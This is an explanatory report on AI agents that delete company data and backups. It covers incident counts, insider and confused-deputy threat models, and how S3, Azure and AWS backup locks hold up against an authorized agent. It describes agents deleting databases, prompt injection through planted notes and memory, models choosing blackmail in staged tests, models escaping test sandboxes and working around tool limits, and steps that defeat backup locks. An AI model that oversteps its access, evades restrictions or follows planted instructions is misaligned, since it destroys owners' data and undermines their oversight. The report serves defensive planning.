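Unlike a ransomware crew, neither the PocketOS agent nor the DataTalks.Club agent appears to have looked for backups. The first asked to delete a volume and the second a set of cloud resources, and the platforms deleted the attached backups along with them. Crane and Grigorev learned only afterward that the backups were tied to what the agents deleted. A company that watches closely for attempts to find or tamper with its backups could still miss this kind of loss, because the only visible act is the deletion of something else.

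All three owners recovered their data, but only Lemkin could do it himself. Crane and Grigorev each depended on a copy that his provider had kept beyond the customer's reach, which neither had planned to do. Grigorev hadn't known that AWS might have one, and Crane didn't know for more than a day whether Railway did.

### Counting the cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the largest published collection of such incidents, with 188 cases in which AI systems harmed an organization without any outside attacker. It comes from Cyera, a data security company that sells a product for this problem, Agent Guardian. Cyera promoted the product's launch in a series that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

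The researchers began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, the security press, AI safety research and online discussions among practitioners. They used a series of Claude Opus 4.7 prompts to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of agent-caused damage that the researchers considered verified and relevant to businesses, including the 188.

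The total is hard to check. Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 incidents in one place as cases of direct harm with no attacker, and in another as cases that directly involved companies' production systems, which is a different criterion. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but they don't explain the difference.

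Some of their examples also only loosely count as damage to a business. One is a user's complaint on GitHub that an agent had erased much of a Windows computer's main drive. In another, an agent moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of a user's own trading accounts. The PocketOS entry listed some data as permanently lost a month after Railway had recovered it. PocketOS is one of the best-known cases, so some of the entries for obscure ones probably contain errors too.

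With those reservations, the collection shows that PocketOS wasn't an isolated case. Halamish and Tokarev classify 65 incidents as deletion or destruction of code, mostly by programming agents. The agents deleted databases, cloud resources, files and the version history of software. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how many of the 65 incidents involved backups.

The researchers found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of programming agents, which is plausible. The same rise could occur if the number of agents in use grew quickly while each became safer, or if journalists and users started reporting such failures more often.

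None of this gives a failure rate per agent. The 7,246 figure counts incident records and leaves out agents that ran without incident, so 188 divided by 7,246, or 2.6%, is not the rate at which agents cause harm. If there were 100 destructive deletions in a year, that could mean 10,000 agents with a 1 in 100 chance each, or a million agents with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent administer its storage.

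Surveys don't show how often agents delete data either. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a figure from the research firm EMA that counts organizations rather than incidents. A company where one of 500 agents once opened the wrong folder could count the same as a company whose agents overstep every week. Acting out of scope also covers much more than deleting data.

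Public cases are also a skewed sample. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev are all founders who wrote about their losses online, and a large company would often have reasons to keep quiet. Halamish and Tokarev expect that many incidents go unreported. Each of the three founders also lost a live database, which is hard to overlook. If an agent deleted only old backups, the owner might not find out until they needed them, and might never connect the loss with the agent.

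We also can't tell from these stories whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace. Administrators delete the wrong database too, and a fair comparison would need the number of destructive mistakes each group makes per thousand administrative tasks. Cloud providers are in the best position to collect this data because they receive every deletion request. But when an agent uses a credential made for something else, as at PocketOS, the provider may not be able to tell which deletions the agent made.

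## Is an insider the right model for an AI agent?

Calling an AI agent an insider is attractive mainly because it lets companies reuse their long experience with employees who could do serious damage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommended this approach in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay published on October 10, 2026. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised" and that companies should plan for both, but he doesn't claim that AI models are malicious.

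An insider is one possible threat model for an AI agent. A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, with what access and by which steps. A company that picks a poor one may spend money on the wrong backup defenses.

### The argument for treating agents as insiders

Nadella notes that when an ordinary program deletes the wrong file, engineers can trace the deletion to particular code, but they can't yet trace an AI model's behavior to specific training data or internal settings. A company therefore can't determine what a model will do by inspecting it. Nadella adds that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the company of responsibility.

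Employers can't inspect their employees' minds either, so they give each person an identity, limit privileges, log activity and contain the damage any one person can do. Nadella would apply the same measures to models, but says the controls "must sit outside the model". He bases this on a 1970s security principle that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be out of that program's reach.

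By that standard, the booking company has a control if it removes its agent's permission to delete snapshots, but not if it only instructs the agent never to delete them. The safety rules at PocketOS weren't a control either. Nadella also warns that using one opaque model to watch another may leave a company with "nested black boxes". A storage permission doesn't have this problem, since anyone can check it by trying to delete something.

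Microsoft began selling products based on this argument nine days later. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026), Nadim Abdo, a corporate vice president, presented new features of two Microsoft products for containing the risk from agents. According to Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, argued that companies often give agents too many privileges, and that models built to pursue results will sometimes reach a goal in ways nobody intended. One of the new features gives each agent a risk score and restricts the agent's access as the score rises.

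In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (2026), consultant Mark Neely objects that "Microsoft sells the watcher" and profits from the fear its announcement creates. He also says the warning should be taken seriously because companies rarely talk down systems in which they have invested billions. Whatever Microsoft's motives, a company can follow the central advice without buying anything new, because removing a deletion permission from an agent's account usually just requires changing settings.

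Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They argue that AI models in government agencies already meet both parts of the usual definition, authorized access and the potential for harm. They conclude that the models' insider risk can be "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, and may be higher because agencies have programs for detecting human insiders but none for models.

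That is a fair description of what the storage service receives, a valid request from an authorized account. But Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to adapt the measures it uses for people, such as continuous vetting and early intervention with troubled employees, to AI agents. How well those measures would work on an agent depends on why it does harm and how closely it resembles an employee.

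### Misreading, prompt injection and unshared aims

An agent may misread its task. Suppose the booking company asks its agent to cut the storage bill. The agent finds 30 snapshots, sees that nobody has opened most of them, and deletes all but the latest. This lowers the bill as asked, but the company can no longer recover from slow damage that began last week.

The company mostly needs time to notice this kind of mistake and a way to undo the deletion. Modest protections may be enough, because an agent that has misread its task isn't trying to destroy backups. If the service refuses the deletion, the agent may report the refusal and look for savings elsewhere. The snapshots most at risk are those that look like waste because they are old, large, unlabeled and never opened, as many good backups are.

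Prompt injection is different because someone other than the agent intends the harm. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the text causes the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker could book a dental appointment online and type instructions into the notes box. If the company later asks its agent to find out why some notes display badly, the agent reads those instructions. It then acts on them with its own credentials, even though the attacker has never logged in to the company's systems.

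Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains why this works. An agent should rank the sources of its instructions, with its developer first, then the business running it, then the user, and last anything it reads while working. Most agents don't reliably enforce that order. Tool results such as web pages or database records enter the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model may give them equal authority.

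An attacker who can steer the agent can also plan several steps ahead. Chu notes that authorized actions that are harmless alone can cause harm in combination. The attacker might have the agent shorten the retention period from 30 days to one, which looks like a way to save money, then corrupt the appointments and wait. By the time a clinic complains, the service has deleted the clean snapshots on schedule. The company therefore has to protect the retention setting as carefully as the snapshots.

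The delay can be much longer if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. Chu describes planted text that enters this memory during one task and influences an unrelated task weeks later, so neither session's records show both cause and effect. In one experiment he cites, an attack called MINJA planted memory entries 98.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often an agent would then delete anything.

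Prompt injection also complicates recovery. If the attacker's instructions are in the appointment notes, every snapshot taken since they were added contains them too. An agent that resumes work on a restored database could read the instructions and delete the database again. The company should therefore keep the agent switched off until someone has found the instructions and removed them, including from the agent's memory, which isn't necessary after an accidental deletion.

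An agent may also pursue an aim its owners don't share, which researchers call misalignment. An appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's 2025 account of experiments that placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces, where they met obstacles to their goals. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic compared them to a trusted employee who suddenly starts working against the company.

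The researchers had built those scenarios to provoke such behavior. Pistillo and colleagues, who list similar results, acknowledge that misbehavior in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean that models will misbehave at work. The list is still relevant to backups because it includes sabotage, gaining access covertly, and lying to the people in charge. An agent that did all three would resemble Storm-0501, the group that removed the locks blocking its deletions. The company would need at least one copy that the agent had no way to unlock. Someone other than the agent would also have to check that this copy could be restored, because the agent could report that every backup was healthy when none was.

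Chu uses the term "agentic insider threat" only for misalignment, which excludes an agent that misreads a request or follows planted text. Nadella's reasoning covers both of these cases. Chu adds that testing before deployment can't detect the threat, because the agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only afterward. This is true only because he defines the threat as something that passes the tests. It doesn't show that tests miss all misaligned models, and Anthropic's incident reports from 2026 describe several failures that evaluations found.

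When an AI agent deletes a backup snapshot, the company may not know for days whether the agent misread its task, followed instructions planted in text it read, or had an aim of its own. The company has to choose its backup defenses before it knows the cause. Backups that survive deliberate sabotage will also survive a misunderstanding, but backups designed only for misunderstandings may fail against an agent that is following planted instructions or pursuing its own aim.

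### How an agent differs from an employee

Employees who sabotage their employers usually have a personal reason. The administrative assistant in Carnegie Mellon's collection deleted her company's data when she believed she was about to lose her job, a motive an AI agent doesn't have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a series of incidents that summer partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to the company's models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An employer looking for resentment would not have found it, because the models were too committed to their assigned tasks.

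Fear of punishment keeps many employees honest, including some with a grievance. An employee who deletes backups may face dismissal and prosecution, and logs deter people because they know their names are in them. A company can revoke an agent's credentials or replace the model, but it can't fine or imprison the agent. Developers train models to avoid destructive actions, and this may work well, but it doesn't depend on anyone catching the agent afterward. For an agent, a log is therefore mainly useful for investigation and repair. Even with a log, it may be unclear who should answer for the loss. Chu traces responsibility through the developer of the model, the company that configured the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

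AI agents give weaker warning signs than human insiders in some ways and better ones in others. Insider programs look for people who may be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act", a phrase Pistillo and colleagues take from US government guidance. The network engineer who wiped his former employer's virtual machines had been dismissed, which was itself a reason to check what access he still had. An agent, however, can go from routine work to deleting a database within a single task.

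On the other hand, many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which employees don't do. Nadella wants this reasoning to be readable but warns against relying on it, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that it reflects what the model is doing. A company could also test an agent in a way it couldn't test a person, by running the same agent a thousand times on a copy of the booking system, with fake snapshots, and counting how often it deletes one.

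An agent works without the pauses a person takes, and this matters more than how fast it runs a single command. A person can also delete a database with one command, and the nine seconds at PocketOS included finding the token and sending the request. But a human administrator stops to read a warning, goes to lunch, or mentions the plan to a colleague. An agent can make hundreds of changes in an afternoon without stopping, so a company that relies on somebody noticing the changes has less time to catch them.

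Agents also differ from human insiders in that many of them may be copies. Ten administrators have different habits and blind spots, but ten agents may all run the same model. This weakens an old protection against insiders, which is to divide authority between two people. Suppose each of two administrators would wrongly agree to delete a good backup 1 time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will agree 1 time in 10,000. But if two agents run the same model and read the same misleading file label, the second might agree with 90% of the first one's mistakes. The chance that both agree is then 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1 in 111. The company would have two approvals on record but hardly more protection than one agent provides. Nadella's essay includes a rule against this, that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

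Employees also usually know the context better than an agent does. A long-serving employee of the booking company might know that the snapshot called "old-test-2" is the only copy from before a botched upgrade, and that a clinic's lawyer has asked for it. The agent has this information only if somebody wrote it down where the agent looked. According to Neely's summary of her post, Gallot makes the same point about models in general, saying they are trained to complete tasks and not to exercise an organization's judgment. Yet an agent with access to the company's documents may have more information than any single employee about where everything is stored and which credential opens it.

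That kind of knowledge lets an insider do harm without deleting anything. Pistillo and colleagues cite the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fiber-optic network. His offense was denying the city administrative control over parts of it. An agent could lock its owners out by accident, for example by replacing the backup store's passwords during routine maintenance and failing to save the new ones. The data would be intact but unusable until somebody found another way in. The British security center's passphrase on paper is meant to provide one.

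Measures that limit what an insider can do carry over to agents much better than measures aimed at the insider's character or motives. Denying permission to delete a backup works against both people and agents. Background checks, warnings about prosecution and exit interviews have no real equivalent for an agent. A second approver helps only if that approver is likely to make different mistakes from the agent's.

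### Four other ways to think about an agent

Some security engineers would treat the agent as untrusted software rather than as an employee. Companies already run programs they don't fully trust in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to everything else. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends containing agents in a similar way and says the company also limits the privileges of "employee accounts, software and devices". The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, was also about programs. On this view, calling the agent an insider only tempts companies to give it the trust that a good employee earns.

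The practical difference between treating an agent as an insider and treating it as an untrusted program is whether it should ever have permission to delete backups. A company might give a senior administrator that permission after years of good work. It wouldn't give it to an untrusted program, and would instead use a fixed rule that deletes each snapshot after 30 days. The rule seems the better policy for backups, and it would rarely get in the agent's way, since few of its tasks require deleting a backup early.

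An agent is also a third party's product. The booking company doesn't train the model, may not choose when the supplier replaces it with a new version, and can't question the people who built it. Nadella's separation of "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" fits this view. Neely asks executives who can stop an agent that handles sensitive data, and whether those people answer to the supplier or to the executives.

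On this view, the company would worry most about depending on one supplier. It would keep a backup outside any service that also provides the agent, and make sure people could restore it without the agent. At Replit, the same service supplied the agent, the database and the means of recovery. Recovery worked, but the customer depended on Replit for all of it. A company that thought only about insiders might put the backup under a different employee's control but leave it with the same supplier.

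Prompt injection is the best argument for a third view, that the agent is a confused deputy. In computer security, this means a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its privileges. The program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, even though it isn't disloyal and the permissions may be appropriate for its job. The agencies' example of the agent that deleted firewall logs fits exactly, because the user who asked was outside the privileged IT group and couldn't have deleted them alone.

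The remedy is to check whose request the agent is carrying out. If a receptionist asks the booking company's agent to delete a snapshot, the control plane should apply the receptionist's permissions and refuse. Riley reports that Microsoft's new controls work partly this way, since they stop an agent from holding more authority than the person it works for. This check doesn't help when an administrator starts the agent and the agent then reads an attacker's note, because the administrator is allowed to delete snapshots. For that case, the company would have to keep the agent that reads customers' text separate from any agent that can change storage.

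The most skeptical view is that agents bring nothing new and only inherit bad permissions. Considerable evidence supports it. PocketOS kept a token with full permissions in an ordinary file, and Replit's customer used one database for both testing and live data. A careless trainee or a faulty script could have destroyed the same data. On this view, the whole budget should go to finding old tokens and narrowing permissions, and agents are no reason to add another backup.

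Much of that work is worth doing first. But a bad permission can become more dangerous when something new starts using the system. The booking company's leftover migration token might sit in a settings file for years because no employee has a reason to open the file and no script is written to use the token. An agent trying to get past an error might read the file and try the token within a minute. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) describes this combination of legitimate credentials and improvisation. A company can rarely be sure it has found every such token, so it still has reason to keep one backup copy that would survive the misuse of a token it missed.

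The four views are compatible. The insider model identifies the central problem, authorized access. The untrusted-software model is a better guide to how many permissions an agent should have, and the confused-deputy model explains prompt injection better than either. All four start from access that somebody gave the agent or left within its reach.

### When agents go beyond their access

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began reporting that their models had entered systems without authorization. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on July 30 that Claude models had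 gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

By September there was a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

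The test conditions limit how far these cases apply to an agent that maintains a database. The models were working on cybersecurity exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. A model that has learned to expect a simulated target may attack a real one by mistake. That explanation fits an incident at the UK AI Security Institute less well, because the testers there had deliberately turned on internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (about 21%) and affected real people and organizations. That rate comes from one demanding test with the safeguards off, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

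The milder cases are closer to what a company might see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. But in each case, the model found another way to do what a restriction was meant to prevent.

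Removing an agent's "delete" permission isn't enough to protect backups. An agent at the booking company that can't delete a snapshot might still be able to shorten its retention period, overwrite it, or destroy the key that decrypts it. An agent with no hidden aim could do one of these things just to finish its task of cutting the storage bill. The company should look for every permission that could lead to the loss of a backup.

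Some specialists already treat an agent as a possible attacker on the systems that run it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security. Threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. The ranking also records opinions about what to study, so it is not evidence that such attacks are common.

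A threat model limited to the access a company has granted would leave out the PocketOS token. Adding every credential the agent can find would cover the token, but not an agent that exploits a software flaw or a connection nobody knew was open. The booking company can't list undiscovered flaws, but it can still require that at least one backup survive even if the agent obtains every credential stored on the company's connected systems, including the administrator's.

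## Which backup defenses still work against an authorized agent?

Defenses that keep intruders out don't protect a backup from an agent that has the administrator's password. One way to test a defense against such an agent is to send a request to destroy the backup using valid credentials. The defense works if the system refuses the request, delays it long enough for someone to step in, or carries it out in a way the company can reverse. If the backup is lost, the defense only stops callers who lack valid credentials.

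Most interfaces would fail this valid-caller test, as Railway's did at PocketOS, because they carry out any request that comes with a valid credential. Customers want that for nearly every request, but backups need an exception, and there are two ways to make one. The service can refuse everybody, for example by not deleting a file before a set date. Or the backup can be kept where none of the caller's credentials work. This separation gets weaker each time someone adds a permission or leaves a token in a file. A refusal that applies to everybody doesn't have that problem, but an owner who sets the wrong date can't override it.

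### Four delete requests to Amazon S3

Suppose the booking company exports its database to a file in S3 every night. With versioning on, S3 keeps each export as a separate version under the same name. S3's Object Lock feature blocks deletion of a version until a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, while in compliance mode nobody can. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how S3 would respond to an agent's requests.

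| The agent's request | S3's answer | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file, with no version number | 200 OK | Every version, hidden behind a delete marker |
| Delete a version locked in governance mode, without the bypass permission | 403 Access Denied | The version and its lock |
| Delete the same version, using the bypass permission | Success | Nothing of that version |
| Delete a version locked in compliance mode, from any login | 403 Access Denied | The version and its lock |

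If a delete request doesn't include a version number, S3 keeps every version of the file and adds a delete marker, an empty entry that hides the file. Removing the marker makes the newest version visible again. S3 still returns the standard success code, so the agent would probably report that it had deleted the backup. A restore script might also fail because it couldn't find the file. Anyone who doesn't know that the versions are still there could give up on intact data, as Lemkin nearly did at Replit.

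When a delete request names a specific version, the outcome depends on the lock's mode. To override a governance lock, the caller needs the bypass permission and must also send a header, an extra line in the request, telling S3 to ignore the lock. An agent working from the command line would have to add that header, perhaps after a first attempt had failed. The S3 console, the website where people manage their files, includes it by default, so an agent with the permission that operates the console through a browser could delete a locked version much as it would any other file. The same permission also lets a caller shorten or remove the lock, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*.

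Administrator accounts commonly have every S3 permission, including this one. Governance mode would protect the export from the booking company's receptionist and from an agent with a tightly limited account, but not from an agent that finds the administrator's session.

Compliance mode nearly passes the test. Even the root user, the login with full control of the account, can't delete a locked backup in S3, and nobody can change the mode or shorten the retention period. The only exception AWS names is deleting the whole account. For its separate backup service, AWS says a closed account stays suspended for 90 days with its backups intact. If nobody reopens the account by then, AWS deletes the backups, locked or not. The company therefore still has to keep the root login away from the agent, though it would have three months to notice that its account had been closed.

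S3 also offers a legal hold, which blocks deletion until someone removes it. The governance override doesn't affect it, but anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them, so a fully privileged agent would need only one more request to remove the hold before deleting the data.

Other backup products have the same two kinds of lock under different names. AWS Backup, which manages snapshots across Amazon's services, can lock a whole vault of them. Attempts to delete one then fail with the error "RecoveryPoint cannot be deleted or updated", according to AWS's support pages. A vault's compliance lock takes effect only after a grace period of at least three days, during which a privileged caller can still remove it. Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults* explains that an administrator can switch off immutability in Azure Backup when it is "enabled" but not when it is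 "locked". The term "immutable backups" on a product page could mean either kind, so buyers should ask whether their own administrators can undo the lock.

### An account the agent can't log in to

If the booking company copies its snapshots to a second AWS account, an agent with full control of the first account can't delete the copies because it has no permissions in the second. This works without any lock, as long as no credential in the first account gives access to the second.

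AWS warns that when backups and production share a login system, one compromised credential can affect both. Several common conveniences create such a link. A developer may be logged in to both accounts on the same laptop. The backup account may let production's administrators borrow a set of its permissions, called a role. Companies with several AWS accounts also tend to group them under a management account, which has power over the rest. The company can find these links while it lists the credentials the agent can reach.

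If production sends copies to the backup account, it needs a credential for that account, which should only allow adding files. If the backup account fetches the copies instead, it needs permission to read from production, but the agent's machine doesn't need to hold any credential for the backup account.

AWS offers a stricter arrangement, the logically air-gapped vault, which stores backups in accounts owned by AWS instead of the customer. Each vault has a compliance lock and, by default, an encryption key owned by Amazon, according to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*. But AWS acknowledges that someone with root access to the company's backup account or management account can make the backups inaccessible, though they remain safe in the vault. The company would then be locked out of its own backups, as San Francisco was locked out of its own network by Terry Childs.

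AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* proposes a team of trusted people, with accounts in a separate organization, to approve access to the vault. If the company loses its main account, it can request access from a recovery account, and the request succeeds once enough of the team agree. An administrator of the main account can't detach the team from the vault without the team's approval. This is a lot of setup for a company that books dental appointments, which would get much of the benefit from a second account with its own root login and a password that nobody keeps on a work computer.

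### Permission to add but not to delete

A nightly backup job needs to create files but not delete them. If the company gives the job a create-only credential, an agent that obtains the credential can add any number of files, but the storage service will reject its delete requests.

Withholding delete permission may not protect a backup, because overwriting a file also destroys its old contents. Google Cloud requires both the create and the delete permission to replace an existing file, so a create-only credential can't do it. In S3, permission to upload files is enough to replace an existing one, which destroys the old contents unless versioning is on. A caller can attach a condition that makes an upload fail if the name is taken, but an agent could leave the condition out. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024) announced a rule for the storage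 area that rejects any upload without the condition.

If overwriting is blocked, a create-only credential gives much the same protection as write-once storage and costs less. James L made this comparison for the NCSC in 2019 in *Offline backups in an online world*. But the restriction applies to the credential, not the file, so an agent that finds a more powerful credential can delete everything. It couldn't delete a file under a compliance lock.

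Someone or something must have permission to delete old backups, and a caller who can only add files may be able to trick that person or program into deleting the wrong ones. The manual for restic, an open-source backup program, gives the example of a company whose clean-up job keeps the most recent snapshot from each of the last three weeks. An attacker with a create-only credential adds three empty snapshots, each with a false timestamp slightly later than the real one for its week. The next time the job runs, it keeps the empty snapshots and deletes the real ones. restic's *Removing backup snapshots* therefore recommends, as the NCSC does, keeping snapshots for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number.

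An agent could cause the same loss by accident. If the booking company kept only its latest 30 snapshots and an agent tested a repair to the backup job 20 times against an empty database, the next clean-up would delete 20 good snapshots. Keeping snapshots for a fixed time can also fail, as the manual notes. A job that keeps seven days of snapshots will delete the last good one if it is eight days old.

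Create-only access suits AI agents well because few of their tasks involve deleting a backup. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* recommends similar access for automated accounts. The Backup Operator role can run backups and restore from them but can't delete backup data or turn off soft delete.

### A copy with no connection

An agent can't delete a backup on a disconnected disk in a locked cupboard, whatever credentials it holds, because it can't reach the disk. This defense works as long as only a person can plug the disk in.

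An offline backup disk has to be connected to be updated. A ransomware crew may not be on the network at that moment, but an agent that administers the servers always is. James L's rule deals with this by requiring at least one backup to be offline at all times, which means having two disks and never connecting both at once. If the booking company alternates between two disks each Friday and the agent wipes the connected one, the other still holds the data from a week before. He points out that the popular 3-2-1 rule (three copies, on two devices, one of them off site) doesn't require any copy to be offline. A company can follow that rule and still leave all three copies accessible to one agent.

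He also explains how to take cloud storage "offline". Between backups, the company removes valid credentials from the machines that make them and sets the storage to deny connections. He considers this as good as unplugging a drive, and against ransomware on an office computer it probably is. It's weaker against an agent with administrator rights, because the setting that denies connections is on the control plane, where the agent can change it back. Cloud storage is offline to such an agent only if that setting is controlled by an account the agent can't use.

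A disk in a cupboard is up to a week out of date, takes longer to restore from, and depends on somebody remembering to update it every Friday. For the booking company, it makes more sense as a last resort than as the only backup.

### Deletions that take effect later

When an agent deletes a backup under soft delete, the service returns a success message and starts a waiting period. Soft delete protects the backup only if the agent can't shorten that period and somebody notices the deletion before it ends.

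Azure Backup's soft delete feature keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default and up to 180 days if the customer chooses, with the first 14 days free. A caller with administrator rights could once turn soft delete off and then delete everything immediately. Microsoft has been removing this option, and in some regions Azure now enforces soft delete however the request is made. In regions where the change is still in preview, a caller using an older version of the API can still turn soft delete off and destroy backups at once. An agent running an old script could do this without looking for a loophole. Customers can also choose an "always-on" setting, after which nobody, including global administrators, can shorten the soft-delete period on that vault.

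Soft delete in Azure also covers older backups that become due for deletion because someone shortened the retention period. Azure keeps these for the waiting period too. Exceptions include the log backups of some databases, and the snapshots that Azure keeps for fast restores of virtual machines, which a caller can delete early.

The delay before a deletion becomes permanent should depend on what the agent deleted. When a live database disappears, customers complain within hours, so the 48 hours that Railway now allows would be ample in a case like PocketOS. A missing backup can go unnoticed until someone needs it, and the booking company might not need one until after even Azure's maximum of 180 days. A service that applies the same delay to both gives too little time to recover deleted backups.

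Whether a backup defense works also depends on the level at which the deletion happens. In May 2026, a Railway customer lost the tables of a production database to a DROP command, which runs inside the database. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked whether the copies that had saved PocketOS could help, and was told on Railway's support forum that they couldn't. PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway manages, but here the volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse individual commands, and the customer hadn't set up backups. An agent with a database password can send the same command, and soft delete on the volume wouldn't be triggered.

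### Asking a second person

Under multi-party approval, the agent's request fails until someone else agrees to it. Azure Backup does this with a Resource Guard, a separate object owned by someone other than the backup administrator. If an agent with the backup administrator's login tries to delete the booking company's backups, Azure checks whether that login also has a role on the guard and rejects the request if it doesn't. The guard's owner can allow the request by granting the role for a limited time.

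Multi-user authorization works only if the backup administrator's login is kept separate from the approver's. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* lists three roles that the backup administrator must not have on the guard, because any of them would allow self-approval. Microsoft rates the protection highest when the guard is in a different tenant, a separate customer directory with its own logins. It accepts that in a small organization one person may do both jobs, using two accounts. If that person is signed in to both accounts on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent can approve its own request.

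The guard owner's approval also isn't limited to one deletion, because Azure checks for the role and not for a particular deletion. If the owner grants the role for an hour so that an agent can remove the backups of one retired server, the check would not stop the agent from removing the backups of another server in the same vault during that hour.

The guard always covers attempts to turn off soft delete or remove the guard itself. By default it also covers deleting backups, shortening retention, stopping backups, changing encryption settings and disabling immutability, though a company can exclude any of these. Microsoft leaves approval off only for restores. That saves time in an emergency, but an agent that tries to fix a fault by restoring last night's snapshot over the live database would erase today's bookings. The guard doesn't protect the live data, since it covers only requests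 made to the backup vault.

Of these defenses, only multi-party approval can let a destructive request through because someone was persuaded to approve it. It's worth having for requests that a company sometimes needs to make, such as deleting a former client's backups.

### What a lock leaves open

Suppose the booking company takes the most thorough option available and locks every nightly snapshot in compliance mode for 30 days. The agent can't delete any of them, but it can still send requests that leave the company with no useful backups a month later.

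One way an authorized agent can get around a backup lock is to stop the nightly backup job. The lock protects only existing copies, so it doesn't prevent this. When the job stops, the company has 30 good snapshots. Ten days later, as old ones expire, it has 20, the newest ten days old. After 30 days it has none.

An agent could stop new backups by trying to shorten how long they are kept. AWS lets a company set a minimum retention period on a locked vault, and any backup job with a shorter period fails. If the minimum is seven days and an agent told to save money cuts retention in the backup plan from 30 days to one, the vault rejects every new snapshot from then on. In S3, by contrast, a lock period set on an individual upload overrides the storage bucket's default, so an agent could upload tonight's export with a one-day lock unless the company had also written a policy setting a minimum.

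Deleting the encryption key is worse, because it affects snapshots that already exist. The lock preserves the encrypted data, but nobody can read it without the key. AWS waits 30 days by default before deleting a key, but the caller can choose any wait from 7 to 30 days, so an agent could pick seven. The company could then lose the key while its newest snapshot still had more than three weeks left on its lock. Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during the wait. AWS warns that the data is unrecoverable after that.

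The key stops working as soon as the waiting period starts, but the customer may not notice. Many services use the main key only to decrypt a second key, which encrypts the data. A program that already has the second key can keep running until it next needs the main one. The booking company's database might run normally all week while the only key to its backups was awaiting deletion. AWS does log the deletion request, and a customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the waiting period.

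An agent could delete an encryption key for an innocent reason. AWS lists avoiding the cost and trouble of keeping unused keys as a reason to delete them, but it doesn't record how much data each key has encrypted. A key that protects only backups isn't used to read data until somebody restores one, so it would look much like an unneeded key to an agent trying to cut waste.

Keeping a master key on paper, as the NCSC suggests, helps if the company encrypts its own backups. It doesn't help with the usual kind of key in AWS's key service, even if the company supplied the key material and kept a copy. AWS ties the encrypted data to the original key entry, so once that entry is deleted, a new one with the same material can't decrypt the data.

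The company can protect the key better by letting AWS own it, since customers can't delete AWS-owned keys. It can also keep the key in a separate account, because AWS doesn't allow anyone to schedule the deletion of a key from a different account. If the key has to stay where it is, the company can restrict the waiting periods a caller may choose before deletion. A rule that permits only 30 days would at least rule out the seven-day option.

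The agent can also leave the backups alone and damage the data. A lock preserves whatever the nightly job captures, so if nobody notices the damage for 30 days, all the company's locked snapshots will contain it. The company could lock snapshots for longer, but keeping every night's copy for a year is expensive. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. That comes to about 42 copies instead of 365, and it would have let the booking company recover from six weeks of garbled phone numbers.

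### Does immutability settle the matter?

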